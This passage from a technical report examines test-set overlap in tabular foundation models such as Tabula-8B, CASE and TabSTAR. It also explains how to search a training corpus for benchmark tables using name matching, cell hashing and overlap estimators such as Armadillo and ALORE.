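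The quartile datasets are more relevant to overlap. Tabula-8B led Alpaca+Q by 17.9 points on the 12 stock and financial datasets, the kind for which the researchers had found labelled copies in T4. On the other 14, it trailed by 0.1 points. They infer that memorisation and practice with the answer format explain Tabula-8B's strong results better than any skill with tables does.

Two things weaken the second half of that result. Neither model did much better than guessing on the 14 datasets, so they are weak evidence of what Tabula-8B can do on clean data. The comparison also leaves out the 20 datasets that Gorla and Puduppully had set aside to train Alpaca+Q, which would have been more informative. Tabula-8B's average lift was 35.6 points over all 46 quartile datasets and 34.0 over the 26 in the comparison, which implies about 38 points on the missing 20. Only two of those 20 are price histories,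 one for shares in the games company Roblox and one for gold. Without them the average is still about 35 points, more than five times the figure for the 14 datasets. Some of the other 18 may have copies in T4 or shortcuts of their own, but the result of −0.1 depends heavily on which datasets happened to remain.

The control model may also have had some overlap. Four of its 20 training datasets are about insurance charges, and one of the 14 test datasets is about the price of medical insurance. Alpaca+Q's accuracy on that dataset was 83.4%, compared with 65.9% for Tabula-8B and 32.4% for plain Alpaca. Alpaca+Q appears to have trained on the same records, or very similar ones, under another name. On the other 13 test datasets, Tabula-8B leads by a little over 1 point.

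### Whether the copies caused the scores

Gardner and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to the re-audit, but their original paper reports that Tabula-8B trained on only about 8 billion of the roughly 100 billion tokens (word fragments) in T4. This casts doubt on Gorla and Puduppully's statement that the model was trained on every row of the labour table, with its label. If the training software drew tables at random, a table that appears once in T4 had about an 8% chance of being used, and a record with copies in four tables had about a 28% chance of being used at least once. The share of T4 used may have been smaller still, since the developers report 40,000 training steps of roughly 600 rows each, or 24 million rows, which is about 1% of the corpus.

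Training on a table also did not guarantee that the model learned its labels. The software chose one suitable column per table at random, and the training loss covered only that column. If it picked another column of the labour table, the women's employment status was only part of the input. A copy in the corpus therefore shows that the model could have learned the answers, but is only weak evidence that it did.

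Near-perfect scores still need an explanation, and the results that Gardner and colleagues published for each dataset help to find one:

| Dataset | Tabula-8B, no labelled rows | Tabula-8B, 4 rows | XGBoost, 4 rows | XGBoost, 32 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's labour force | 89.1% | 99.2% | 50.8% | 98.6% |
| Bitcoin price, 2014–2023 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 24.7% | 89.9% |
| Pokémon type | 97.7% | 98.4% | 6.0% | 12.8% |
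| Peloton weekday | 98.4% | 99.2% | 15.1% | 16.4% |

XGBoost reached 98.6% on the labour table with only 32 rows and no pre-training, so the task must be easy. This is probably because the columns include each woman's hours worked and her wage, as the sample prompts in the re-audit show. Both are zero in row 728, which describes a woman outside the labour force. Columns like these give away the target, which is leakage in the older sense. Alpaca had the same columns and reached only 70.3%, so a language model doesn't automatically exploit them. But training on millions of other tables could have taught Tabula-8B to do so, even if it hadn't memorised the data on these 753 women.

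The price datasets have a similar shortcut, as Gorla and Puduppully themselves point out. The Bitcoin prompt for 27 May 2019 includes the day's lowest price, 8,669, and its highest, 8,907. The closing price must lie between them, so it must be in the quartile from 7,698 to 20,297. The prompt also gives the adjusted closing price, which is identical to the closing price on most recent days. A model can solve the task by comparing numbers, and XGBoost had largely learned to do this after 32 rows.

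This makes the 17.9-point lead on stock datasets hard to interpret. Tabula-8B may have memorised particular days from the many price histories in T4, or it may simply have had more practice at placing one price between two others. Alpaca+Q had only the Roblox and gold tables to practise on.

The knowledge needed for the Pokémon and Peloton tasks may not have come from T4. Alpaca+Q scored 96.8% on the Pokémon dataset and 94.2% on Peloton, although neither its instructions nor its 20 quartile datasets taught it about Pokémon types or weekdays. Most of what it needed must already have been in Llama 3-8B. The presence in T4 of all 98 rows that Alpaca got wrong is therefore much weaker evidence of memorisation than it first appears. T4 may well also contain the rows that Alpaca got right.

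Meta has not disclosed the pre-training data of Llama 3, so nobody outside the company can search it. There is some evidence that language models of this kind have learned particular public tables. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports how well several models completed rows of well-known datasets and of altered versions. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.54 on the real Adult dataset, a standard benchmark table, and 0.16 on one altered version. But on a table of blood donors it scored 0.19 on the real version and 0.17 on an altered one, which is no sign that it had learned the real table. Gardner and colleagues included the original Llama 3-8B in their tests partly to control for such learning. But that model handles the answer format badly, as its negative lifts show, so its low scores can't be used to determine which tables it has learned.

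#### The datasets nobody searched

Gorla and Puduppully searched mainly for the datasets on which Tabula-8B had done best, and they acknowledge that their search can show that overlap exists but not that it is absent. The search also cannot show whether overlap is more common among high scores than among low ones. To establish that, they would have to search equally hard for the datasets on which Tabula-8B had done worst.

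Tabula-8B did poorly on some widely copied datasets. On a Kaggle version of credit-g, its accuracy was 57.3%, against a baseline of 70.0% from calling every applicant a good risk. On the Pima diabetes table, a standard teaching example, it was 68.4% against a baseline of 65.1%, and on a blood-donation table it was 55.3% against 76.2%. If T4 contains copies of these tables, which seems likely given how much of it comes from GitHub, then overlap often produced no useful memory. This would fit the small share of T4 that the developers used and the evidence from forecasting that a model may need many exposures to a record before it can recall it.

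### How large the effect could be

Gorla and Puduppully recalculated the classification results without five datasets: two on Pokémon, the Peloton and labour tables, and the list of online courses. Tabula-8B's average lead over Alpaca fell from 4.9 points to 4.1, so the five datasets had added roughly 0.8 points. They make up 4% of the total, which implies that the model's lead on them was about 23 points. Not all of that lead is leakage, since it also includes whatever Tabula-8B would have gained from training on other tables.

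The second estimate concerns the developers' headline comparison with XGBoost. With four labelled rows, Tabula-8B was ahead by 48 points on the labour table, 84 on Peloton, 92 on Pokémon, and 72 to 75 on each of the five price datasets. Together these eight datasets add about 1.8 points to the average lead across all 329 datasets, or 3.5 points across UniPredict's 169. Even if all of that lead came from overlap, it would not account for an advantage of 5 to 20 points. Many more datasets could be affected, though, since eleven of the top 20 are stock-price tasks and the re-audit did not cover the other four benchmarks.

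The choice of tasks may be a larger problem for the main result than overlap. Quartile tasks produced most of Tabula-8B's lift, and on many of them one or two columns nearly determine the answer. A language model can identify those columns immediately from their names, while XGBoost needs a few dozen rows. That is a real advantage when labelled data are scarce, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform on harder tables. Removing every copy of a benchmark table from T4 would not change this.

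### An experiment that would measure the effect

The easiest test would use data that the developers may still have. They trained on a small part of T4, so some benchmark tables had copies in that part and others had copies only in the rest. If the developers recorded the order in which their software read the corpus, they could compare the model's performance on the two groups. Chance decided which tables fell into which group, so there would be no reason to expect one group to be easier. The main problem is that the first group would probably be small. At 8% usage, only about five to eight of the 62 to 102 flagged datasets would have had a copy in the training run, unless many of them occur in T4 several times.

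A better design would train two new models. The researchers would first remove every copy of the benchmark datasets they could find from T4, then randomly divide those datasets into two halves. They would insert labelled copies of one half into the first model's training data and of the other half into the second model's, repeating each dataset a fixed number of times. For each dataset, they would compare the score of the model that trained on it with the score of the model that did not, and the average difference would be the gain from overlap. Differences in difficulty would cancel out because both models would be tested on the same datasets, and the effects of Llama 3-8B's earlier training would cancel out because both would start from that model.

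The experiment would need little computing time. The original training run took about six days on eight GPUs, and Gardner and colleagues used runs a tenth as long to compare variants of their method. Two such runs would take little more than a day in total on the same hardware, plus the time for testing. The researchers could also repeat the experiment with one, ten and a hundred copies to find out how many exposures the model needs before its score rises.

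The experiment would not measure task-level overlap, because the bus schedules and power-grid logs would remain in both training sets. For the Peloton task, one could separately ask both models for the weekdays of dates several decades in the future, which few tables in T4 are likely to contain. A model that had only memorised pairs of dates and weekdays would do no better than chance.

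## Finding out what each model was trained on

Few developers release as much information about a model's training as Tabula-8B's developers did. Anyone planning a comparison therefore has to find out which data each model was pre-trained on and how much of that an outsider can check.

### One record per model

A useful record has five entries: the base model whose weights the developers started from, the pre-training corpus, any later fine-tuning, the datasets on which the developers chose between versions of the model (validation data), and the source of each fact. Most of the record for Real-TabPFN-2.5 comes from Prior Labs' own report, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025):

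| Entry | Real-TabPFN-2.5 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | TabPFN-2.5 | *TabPFN-2.5* |
| Pre-training corpus | Generated tables only, drawn afresh for each batch | *TabPFN-2.5*; Wahdany and colleagues |
| Later fine-tuning | 43 real tables, 20 from OpenML and 23 from Kaggle | *TabPFN-2.5* |
| Validation data | An in-house collection, datasets not named | *TabPFN-2.5* |

Wahdany and colleagues add that the fine-tuning included a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values, which limits how much of the 43 tables the model can retain. They learned this in a private communication from Lennart Purucker, one of the model's contributors. Readers cannot look that up, so the record should state its source.

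The validation entry is the weak point. Prior Labs trained about 100 models with different settings, scored them on the in-house collection and used the scores to choose the settings for the final training runs. It checked the 43 training tables against this collection and TabArena, but that check does not show whether the collection and TabArena share any datasets. If they do, Prior Labs may have chosen settings that suit part of TabArena, even though the training corpus contains none of it.

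The record also has to name the exact release. TabPFN-2.5 and Real-TabPFN-2.5 appear in the same report, but only Real-TabPFN-2.5 was trained on real tables. According to *Evaluating SAP RPT-1 for Enterprise Business Process Prediction* (2026), the software company SAP offers one open and two commercial versions of its tabular model RPT-1. The paper gives T4 as the training data for RPT-1 in general, which isn't enough to establish what the commercial versions were trained on.

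Second-hand figures can disagree. The same evaluation gives about 3.1 million tables for T4, while Gardner and colleagues described it as having about 4 million. Wahdany and colleagues count 2.18 million in the corpus of the open version, SAP-RPT-1-OSS. Filtering may explain these differences. For the original TabDPT, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues give 112 training tables and Wahdany and colleagues give 123. An evaluator should therefore check each entry against the developers' paper or model card (the page that accompanies a released model) and keep both figures if they conflict.

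### How much developers disclose

A list of datasets is the most useful form of disclosure. Prior Labs gives the name, source and link of each of the 43 tables used to train Real-TabPFN-2.5, after removing those that matched TabArena. Readers can check the list for less obvious overlap. For example, it includes releases 14 and 16 of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, a catalogue of stars and galaxies. If a benchmark contains another release, the evaluator has to decide whether it counts as data from the same source.

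*TabDPT* (2024) lists its training tables with their OpenML numbers, sizes and subject areas. This allowed *FTFM* (2026) to reuse the corpus safely by removing every table that overlapped with TabArena or BeyondArena, which reduced it from 123 tables to 108. TabDPT was trained on the 15 removed tables, about one in eight of the total, so anyone who tests it on those benchmarks needs to know which tables they are.

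Anyone can also download T4, but evaluators can only search it, and a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that a dataset is absent than a complete list would be. This limitation applies to SAP-RPT-1-OSS and to CASE, which Schindler, Schambach and Höhne (2026) trained partly on T4 in *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings*.

Some developers search their own training corpus for evaluation tables and publish the result. *FlexTab* (2026) reports that its corpus of roughly 300,000 tables contains matches for 25 of its 158 evaluation tables, 15 of them from TabArena. Outsiders cannot repeat the search without the corpus.

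Developers of models trained only on generated tables have no list of datasets to publish, but they can describe the generator instead, as *TabICLv2* and *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (2026) do. The clearest statement is on the model card of a small model, *tabUM v1.1*, which rules out training on real-world data, OpenML data and the outputs of other models. The last exclusion matters because a model trained to imitate another can pick up what the other had memorised. Readers usually have to take the developers' word for such statements, but the statements are specific enough that someone could prove them wrong.

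Commercial services often disclose the least. Wahdany and colleagues name Prior Labs, Fundamental, Kumo AI and Neuralk-AI as companies that offer tabular models through an interface returning only predictions. Hudovernik, López and colleagues (2026), in *KumoRFM-2*, describe the training data of Kumo's model for linked tables as "a large corpus of synthetic and real-world data". This description and NVIDIA's *Overview* of the service establish that the model was trained on real tables, but not which ones.

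| Model | Training data | What an outsider can check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | Generated tables, then 43 real ones | Each real table, by name and link | *TabPFN-2.5* |
| TabDPT | 123 real tables | Each table, by OpenML number | *TabDPT*; Wahdany and colleagues |
| FTFM | Generated tables and 108 of TabDPT's | TabDPT's list | *FTFM* |
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 2.18 million real tables | T4, by searching | Wahdany and colleagues |
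| CASE | Gemma 3's training data, then T4 | T4, by searching; nothing for Gemma 3 | Schindler and colleagues |
| FlexTab | About 300,000 real tables | The developers' count of matches | *FlexTab* |
| TabPFN-2.5 | Generated tables | The description of the generator | *TabPFN-2.5* |
| TabICLv2 | Generated tables | The description of the generator | *TabICLv2* |
| tabUM v1.1 | Generated tables | An explicit denial of other data | *tabUM v1.1* |
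| KumoRFM-2 | Generated and real data | A general description | Hudovernik and colleagues |

### What a model inherits

A model built on existing weights inherits whatever those weights retain from earlier training. *TabFORGE* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates artificial tables that resemble a given real one, and its encoder consists of the frozen first layers of Real-TabPFN-2.5. TabFORGE's training data therefore includes the 43 real tables used to train Real-TabPFN-2.5, as well as the datasets on which Jiang and colleagues trained the remaining parts. Both sets matter for the comparison of TabFORGE with 22 other generators on 45 real datasets.

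Some methods that appear task-specific contain pre-trained parts. The *TabPFN-2.5* report uses AutoGluon 1.4, an ensemble that includes the earlier TabPFNv2, as a reference point. Prior Labs also sells a tool that converts TabPFN-2.5 into a set of decision trees for one dataset. The result looks like an ordinary tree method, but its predictions follow those of TabPFN-2.5. An evaluator needs a record of what each such component was trained on.

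Language models bring in the most outside data because they are trained on so much text. *TabSTAR* (Arazi, Shapira and Reichart, 2025) describes a model for tables with text columns, in which a small pre-trained language model, e5-small-v2, accounts for 33 of the 47 million parameters. The paper's team released several versions, each trained without a different dataset, so that every dataset could be tested on a version that had not been trained on it. This covers only the training on tables. A footnote explains that the language model was trained earlier, and withholding a table later cannot undo that training. The same language model also converted text columns into numbers for the boosted trees in the comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, although TabSTAR also adapts part of the language model to each task and the trees do not.

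A language model may have been pre-trained on the rows of a public dataset, as well as on tutorials and forum posts about it. A developer who removes every benchmark table from the fine-tuning data still cannot be sure that the base model has retained nothing useful about the benchmarks.

### Two arguments about CASE

CASE shows how hard it is to tell from the outside what a model was trained on. Schindler and colleagues started from Gemma 3, an open-weight language model from Google, and trained it further on T4. For a new dataset, the model first reads up to 128 labelled training rows. It then reads each row up to the point where it would predict the target. CASE takes the model's internal state at that point as a list of numbers, called an embedding, compresses it to 32 numbers, and adds them to the row as extra columns. An ordinary tabular method then makes the prediction.

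If Gemma 3 has memorized the answer for a row, the embedding may contain it, and the tabular method would then receive the answer as a feature. The paper gives two reasons for thinking that this does not explain the gains it reports.

An earlier study searched T4 for distinctive combinations of column names and cell values from the CARTE benchmark and found none. This is useful evidence that T4 does not contain CARTE's tables, but the search did not cover TabArena or TextTab, the other text-heavy benchmark in the paper. It also does not show what Gemma 3 was trained on.

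The training schedule is a better reason to discount T4. The model trained for 8,500 steps with 128 tables each, so it drew about 1.1 million tables. A table that appears only once in T4 had roughly a 25% to 50% chance of being drawn at all, depending on which figure for the size of T4 is right. As with Tabula-8B, the model is unlikely to have memorized much of any individual table from so few exposures, unless T4 contains many copies of it.

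Google has not disclosed Gemma 3's training data, so Schindler and colleagues base their other argument on the model's behaviour. They argue that a model that had memorised labels should do well with few or no labelled rows, whereas CASE improved steadily as it received more.

Their own results weaken this argument. They averaged accuracy over the classification tasks in CARTE and TextTab, and R², the share of the target's variation that the predictions explain, over the regression tasks:

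| Input to TabICLv2 | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Original columns | 75.9% | 56.4% |
| With simple word-frequency features (TF-IDF) | 80.9% | 69.7% |
| With embeddings made without any labelled rows | 81.7% | 73.7% |
| With CASE | 82.5% | 73.9% |
| With TF-IDF and CASE | 83.1% | 75.5% |

Embeddings made without labelled rows gave nearly nine tenths of CASE's gain in accuracy over the original columns, and almost all of its gain in R². If those embeddings also benefited from TF-IDF, the shares fall to about a third and two thirds. Either way, a good part of the improvement came before the model had read any labelled rows, which is where memorisation would show up, according to the CASE paper.

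That doesn't prove memorisation either. A language model has learned that surgeons usually earn more than clerks, which helps it predict salaries in a table that wasn't in its training data. Improvement with more rows doesn't rule out memorisation, because the extra rows may help the model recognise a table it has memorised.

Schindler and colleagues also replaced the letters in all column names and text values using a fixed cipher. On CARTE, accuracy with CASE fell from 80.8% to 78.2%, about the same as for TabICLv2 with TF-IDF alone. They conclude that CASE relies on the meaning of the text, but the cipher would also prevent a model from recognising a memorised table. Rewording the columns while keeping their meaning would separate the two explanations better.

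Leakage was probably small on TabArena, where adding CASE lowered TabICLv2's accuracy from 88.7% to 88.3% and its R² from 79.9% to 78.5%. Useful memorized labels should have raised the scores. On the text-heavy benchmarks, overlap could explain at most the improvement over TF-IDF, which was 2.2 points of accuracy and 5.8 points of R², because TF-IDF uses word frequencies calculated from the table itself and contains nothing memorized. Nobody knows how much of that improvement is leakage.

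### Excluding a competitor

Arazi and colleagues tested TabSTAR on 50 datasets with text or many-valued columns, and excluded two competing models after checking records of their training data.

TP-BERTa adapts the language model RoBERTa to tables. Its paper lists the pre-training datasets, which include several from the TabSTAR benchmark, such as the football dataset fifa. TP-BERTa also accepts at most 512 tokens per row, and about half of the benchmark's datasets exceed that limit. CM2 was pre-trained on OpenTabs, a collection of more than 2,000 public datasets, many of them from OpenML and Kaggle. Arazi and colleagues judged its overlap with the benchmark too extensive for a usable comparison. According to CM2's code repository, TP-BERTa was trained on a subset of OpenTabs.

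The TabSTAR paper also applies the rule to its own model. It excludes two datasets intended for the benchmark because TabSTAR had been trained on them by mistake. It also trains five versions of the model, each on 350 datasets outside the benchmark and 40 of the benchmark's 50, and tests each version on the remaining ten.

Their training corpus may still overlap with one of the test datasets. They removed fifa, which contains players' wages in the 2022 edition of the video game, but their published list still includes a table called FIFA20-Players and another of 183,142 rows called Football_players_Fifa_stats. Many of the same footballers probably appear in all three. The list doesn't give the target columns, so it is unclear how much the model could have learned about wages. At worst this affects one of the 36 regression datasets, and TabSTAR's main claim is about classification.

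On classification datasets with up to 10,000 training rows, TabSTAR had an average normalised score of 0.809, compared with 0.783 for TabPFN-v2 and 0.756 for tuned CatBoost. The two excluded models, TP-BERTa and CM2, are more similar to TabSTAR than TabPFN-v2 or CatBoost is, because they also use the wording of a table. The results therefore show that TabSTAR did better than tree-based models and TabPFN-v2, but not that its way of using text is better than the alternatives.

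Excluding CM2 was reasonable because so few datasets would have been clean. For TP-BERTa, the TabSTAR paper could have reported results on the datasets that were both clean and short enough, though probably too few of these were classification tasks to support a firm conclusion. It could also have reported results on every dataset TP-BERTa accepts, with a warning about the overlap. A win for TabSTAR would then have been strong evidence, since the overlap favoured TP-BERTa, but a loss would have been hard to interpret.

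Excluding only models with documented overlap also gives developers a reason to document less. Arazi and colleagues could identify the overlap in TP-BERTa because its developers had published a list of its training datasets. They kept TabPFN-v2, whose developers report pre-training on generated tables, but ran it through a hosted service that does not disclose how it processes text.

### When the record is blank

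A missing entry is not evidence for or against overlap. Developers who trained on real tables and then checked for overlap have usually found it. They found overlap in 15 of TabDPT's 123 training tables, matches for 25 of FlexTab's 158 evaluation tables, and possible matches in T4 for 19% to 31% of Tabula-8B's test datasets. For a model trained on undisclosed real tables, some overlap is therefore the sensible working assumption.

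The evaluator can then calculate how large a bonus on the overlapping datasets would be needed to explain the model's lead. If a sixth of the datasets overlap, as in FlexTab's case, a lead of 2 points of accuracy requires an average bonus of about 12 points on those datasets. Overlap is unlikely to explain that much when boosted trees already average 88%, as CatBoost did on TabArena in the tests by Schindler and colleagues. With the same overlap, a half-point lead, such as TabICLv2 had over CatBoost in those tests, requires a bonus of only 3 points. Overlap is an unlikely reason for TabICLv2's lead because its training data were generated, but the same lead from an undocumented model would deserve less trust.

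When a model's training data is undocumented, a poor result is easier to interpret than a good one. Overlap between the training data and the benchmark normally helps a model, so if the model loses to tuned boosted trees, its developers cannot easily blame the benchmark. If it wins, the evaluator can report that it predicted these datasets well, but needs other evidence, such as results on unpublished tables, to claim that it will predict new ones well.

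Asking the developers can also help, and Wahdany and colleagues got one of their facts about Real-TabPFN-2.5 that way. Useful questions are whether the model was trained on any real tables, whether the developers removed the benchmark's datasets from the training data, and which datasets they used to choose the released version. The record should include the date and the answer, or note that none came.

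## Searching a training corpus for benchmark tables

Developers of language models look for test data in a training corpus by searching for shared runs of words, called n-grams. When OpenAI prepared the training text for GPT-3 in 2020, it searched for 13-word runs that also occurred in its benchmarks and deleted them along with the surrounding text. A bug caused the filter to miss many of them, so OpenAI also compared the model's scores on whole benchmarks with its scores on the examples that had no match. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta measured how much of each test example consisted of eight-token runs that also occurred in the pre-training corpus. N-grams work for prose because two writers rarely produce the same 13 words in the same order. They work poorly for tables because the same table can be stored with its rows and columns in a different order, or with each row turned into sentences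 instead of comma-separated cells, and because a run of small whole numbers can occur in thousands of unrelated tables.

A search for tables has to compare names, sizes and cell values. The quickest checks need only a list of datasets, while slower ones need the data themselves or a person's time, so it makes sense to run the quickest first. A match at any step is a reason to look more closely at the two tables. If a check finds no match, the later checks are still needed because they can find copies it missed.

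### Names, sizes and column headings

Every upload to OpenML has its own number. Comparing these numbers takes seconds and gives almost no false matches, but it finds a benchmark table only if the corpus contains the same upload.

Comparing table names finds a little more. Erickson and colleagues began deduplicating TabArena's candidates by converting names to lower case and removing spaces, hyphens and underscores, so that "Bank-Marketing" and "bank_marketing" count as the same name. This misses names that share no wording, so the team looked for those by hand. It also fails to match "magic" with "MagicTelescope". *Real-TabPFN* (Garg, Ali and colleagues, 2025) lists both names among its model's 71 training tables, and they probably refer to the same telescope data. Generic names can also produce false matches, since half a dozen companies may have released a table called "churn".

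Comparing row and column counts can reveal a renamed copy. A training table with 1,000 rows and 21 columns may be a copy of credit-g, which has 20 features and a target. The check fails if someone has dropped a column or removed a few incomplete rows, and it raises many false alarms because round row counts such as 1,000 or 10,000 are common.

Column headings can still identify a table that has lost rows, but matching on them produces the same errors as with Tabula-8B, where generic headings matched unrelated tables and renamed columns hid real copies. Some tables also can't be matched this way, since *Alignment-Guided Largest Table Overlap Size Estimation* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 20% of web tables have no identifiable headings.

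The benchmark *OmniTabBench* (2026) combined headings and sizes to find duplicates among datasets from several repositories. It gave each dataset a fingerprint made from its column names and its numbers of rows and columns. Removing datasets with identical fingerprints cut the collection from 5,012 to 3,847 (23%). Requiring both headings and size to match reduces false alarms but misses a copy with even one row removed. That is acceptable when tidying a benchmark, where a remaining duplicate does little harm. In a search for overlap, a missed copy is the more serious error, so it is better to flag a pair when either the headings or the size matches.

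### Hashing the cells

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number. It always gives identical texts the same number and almost never does so for different texts, so a computer can compare these numbers instead of table rows.

*FlexTab*, from SAP, computed a fingerprint for each row by converting every cell to text, hashing it to a 64-bit number and adding up the numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 2^64. Because addition ignores order, reordering the columns leaves the fingerprint unchanged, and the column headings are not included. For each evaluation table, *FlexTab* sorted the row fingerprints from all training tables with the same number of columns and looked up the evaluation rows by binary search. Finding one row among 300 million takes about 28 steps.

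A small invented table of loan applicants illustrates the method. The number after each cell is its hash. These hashes have three digits instead of 64 bits, so the sums start again from zero at 1,000.

| age | loan | home | risk | Row fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (417) | 1200.40 (862) | own (93) | good (538) | 910 |
| 52 (226) | 800.00 (351) | rent (704) | bad (169) | 450 |
| 28 (683) | 2400.75 (145) | rent (704) | good (538) | 70 |
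| 41 (932) | 650.25 (274) | own (93) | good (538) | 837 |

The hashes in the first row add up to 417 + 862 + 93 + 538 = 1,910, which leaves a remainder of 910 when divided by 1,000. Adding the hashes down a column gives a column fingerprint in the same way. The hashes in the "home" column add up to 1,594, which leaves 594.

Suppose the training corpus contains a copy of this table changed in one respect. The next table shows how much of the original each check still finds.

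| Change to the copy | Column names | Row fingerprints | Column fingerprints | Row fingerprints after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "loan" renamed "amount" | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Columns reordered | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Loans rounded to whole numbers | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the first two rows kept | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
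| "risk" replaced by a credit score | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| "risk" recoded as 1 and 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Row fingerprints fail to match rounded copies of a table because "1200" and "1200.40" are different texts with unrelated hashes. If "1200" hashes to 19, the first row's fingerprint changes from 910 to 67. FlexTab points out that even storing 35 as 35.0 has the same effect.

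#### Normalising the cells

Normalising means writing every cell in a standard form before hashing it. It drops trailing zeros, rounds numbers to the precision of the coarser copy, converts text to lower case, puts dates in one format, and replaces blanks, question marks and "NA" with the same symbol. In the example, rounding the loans in both tables to whole numbers restores all four matches. It would restore only three if the copy's owner had cut off the decimals instead of rounding them, since 2400.75 would be 2400 in the copy but round to 2401 in the original.

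If someone has standardised a column by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, rounding cannot make it match the original. Replacing each value with its rank within the column would, as long as the copy has all the rows. Coarser normalisation also makes unrelated rows look alike, so it is best to search the raw cells first and the normalised cells afterwards.

#### A changed target

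A benchmark's target may differ from the one the corpus builder had in mind. The tables still match if they contain the same columns, because the fingerprint covers every cell and does not depend on which column is the target. The match fails if the copy has a different column in place of the target or encodes the same labels differently.

Column fingerprints still match for three of the four columns in that case. Row fingerprints can work too, because they are sums. Subtracting the hash of "good" from the first row's fingerprint gives 910 − 538 = 372, the fingerprint of that row without its label. If the searcher subtracts each cell's hash in turn, in both tables, any copy that differs in a single column will match. This also works for the rounded loans, even if the searcher doesn't know how they were rounded. However, a table with 20 columns needs 20 extra fingerprints per row.

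#### Subsamples and the matching threshold

FlexTab's developers flagged an evaluation table if at least 10% of its rows matched rows in a single training table. The two-row copy in the example is above this threshold, at 50%. The rule also flags a benchmark table taken from a much larger training table, because all of the benchmark table's rows match.

The search misses a training table that contains only every twentieth row of a benchmark table. It also misses ten such extracts in ten different files, although together they may contain half of the benchmark table. This could matter for a corpus like T4, which holds many pieces of the same price histories. Counting the matches across all training tables would catch these cases.

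#### False alarms from hashes

Accidental collisions between 64-bit hashes are rare enough to ignore. Comparing 300 million training rows with a million evaluation rows takes 3 × 10^14 comparisons, and two unrelated hashes match about once in 1.8 × 10^19, so the chance of any accidental match is about 1 in 60,000.

False alarms occur because different rows can have the same sum, as 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0 do. A table with k columns of zeros and ones has at most k + 1 different row sums. The benchmark table dna has 180 such columns and three classes, so its 3,186 rows have at most 543 different fingerprints. An unrelated table of zeros and ones with the same number of columns could match many of them. Comparing the flagged rows cell by cell, in a fixed column order, shows which matches are real.

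Column fingerprints can match unrelated tables. A column that numbers the rows from 1 to 1,000 matches the same column in any other table, and two yes-or-no columns match if they have the same number of each answer.

### Estimating the overlap between two tables

Real copies often combine several changes, such as a few dropped columns, some rounding and a different selection of rows. For these it is more useful to ask how much of one table can be laid over the other. Lee and colleagues define the overlap ratio of two tables T1 and T2 as

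θ = |O*| / min(|T1|, |T2|),

where |T| is the number of cells in a table and O* is the largest set of cells that agree when the rows and columns of both are reordered as favourably as possible. In the loan example, the copy with rounded loans agrees with the original on 12 cells out of 16, which gives 0.75. The two-row copy has eight cells and all of them agree, so its ratio is 1.

The exact calculation is slow because the number of possible reorderings is huge. *Determining the Largest Overlap between Tables* (Zecchini, Bleifuß et al., 2024) first formally defined the problem and introduced an exact method called Sloth. Sloth takes more than three days to process 100,000 pairs, according to the abstract in the Hasso Plattner Institute's *Paper accepted at SIGMOD Conference 2025* (2025). At that speed, comparing FlexTab's 300,000 training tables with its 158 evaluation tables, about 47 million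 pairs, would take nearly four years.

#### How Armadillo works

The same abstract introduces Armadillo, which estimates the ratio without searching for the best reordering. Armadillo turns a table into a graph with one node for each row, column and cell, and links every cell to its row and column. Each cell's starting description comes from a hash of its value. A graph neural network then repeatedly updates each node from the nodes linked to it, and the average over all nodes gives the table's embedding, a single list of numbers. Training on pairs of tables with known overlap ratios makes the cosine similarity of two embeddings (a measure of how closely they point in the same direction) approximate the ratio. The two labelled datasets, from GitTables and Wikipedia, contain 1.32 million pairs.

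Embedding each table only once saves computation. FlexTab's search needs about 300,000 embeddings, and comparing two of them is trivial. Reordering a table's rows or columns does not change its embedding. Rounding its values still makes the comparison less accurate, because Armadillo was trained on exact matches.

#### Why Armadillo errs

Lee and colleagues find that Armadillo's error grows more than 3.7-fold when they train it on one collection of tables and apply it to another. In some of these tests, it does worse than simple measures that count shared values and ignore how the table is arranged. They give two main reasons. Armadillo embeds each table separately, so averaging over many unrelated cells hides a single shared column, and two tables with similar values in incompatible arrangements get similar embeddings. The network also learns which values are typical of its training collection,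 and the typical values differ in other collections.

The paper's own estimator, ALORE, gives the network some direct comparisons between the two tables and shuffles the codes for cell values during training, so the network can't learn that particular values are typical. It reduces the average error by up to 69% on unfamiliar collections. It is therefore the better starting point for a new search, though some false alarms would remain.

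Part of the trouble is the mix of pairs. *Shape-Agnostic Table Overlap Discovery* (2026) explains that Armadillo's developers chose their pairs so that all sizes of overlap were equally common, but in a real collection nearly all pairs are unrelated. Zecchini, Bleifuß and colleagues found that about 6.5 million pairs among Wikipedia's 2.13 million tables overlap by at least half of the smaller table, or roughly one pair in 350,000. If an estimator wrongly gave a high score to one unrelated pair in 1,000, a search of 47 million pairs would produce about 47,000 false alarms.

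Even the exact ratio can mislead for numeric tables. Two unrelated tables filled with random zeros and ones agree on about half their cells before any reordering. A ratio of 0.5 is therefore no evidence of copying between two tables of yes-or-no answers, though it would be strong evidence between two tables of names and addresses.

### Reading the metadata

The last check is to have a person read the dataset descriptions, the download pages and the papers that first described the data. This is the slowest check, and it works only if someone recorded where the data came from. But it can show that two tables come from the same source even when they have no cells in common.

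The benchmark table ada, with 4,147 rows and 48 features, comes from the census data better known as Adult, which has about 49,000 rows and 14 features. Whoever prepared ada recoded the columns, so a search by name, size, heading or hash would not connect the two. The mfeat tables on OpenML are another example. They describe the same 2,000 handwritten digits using several different sets of measurements, so only their labels match.

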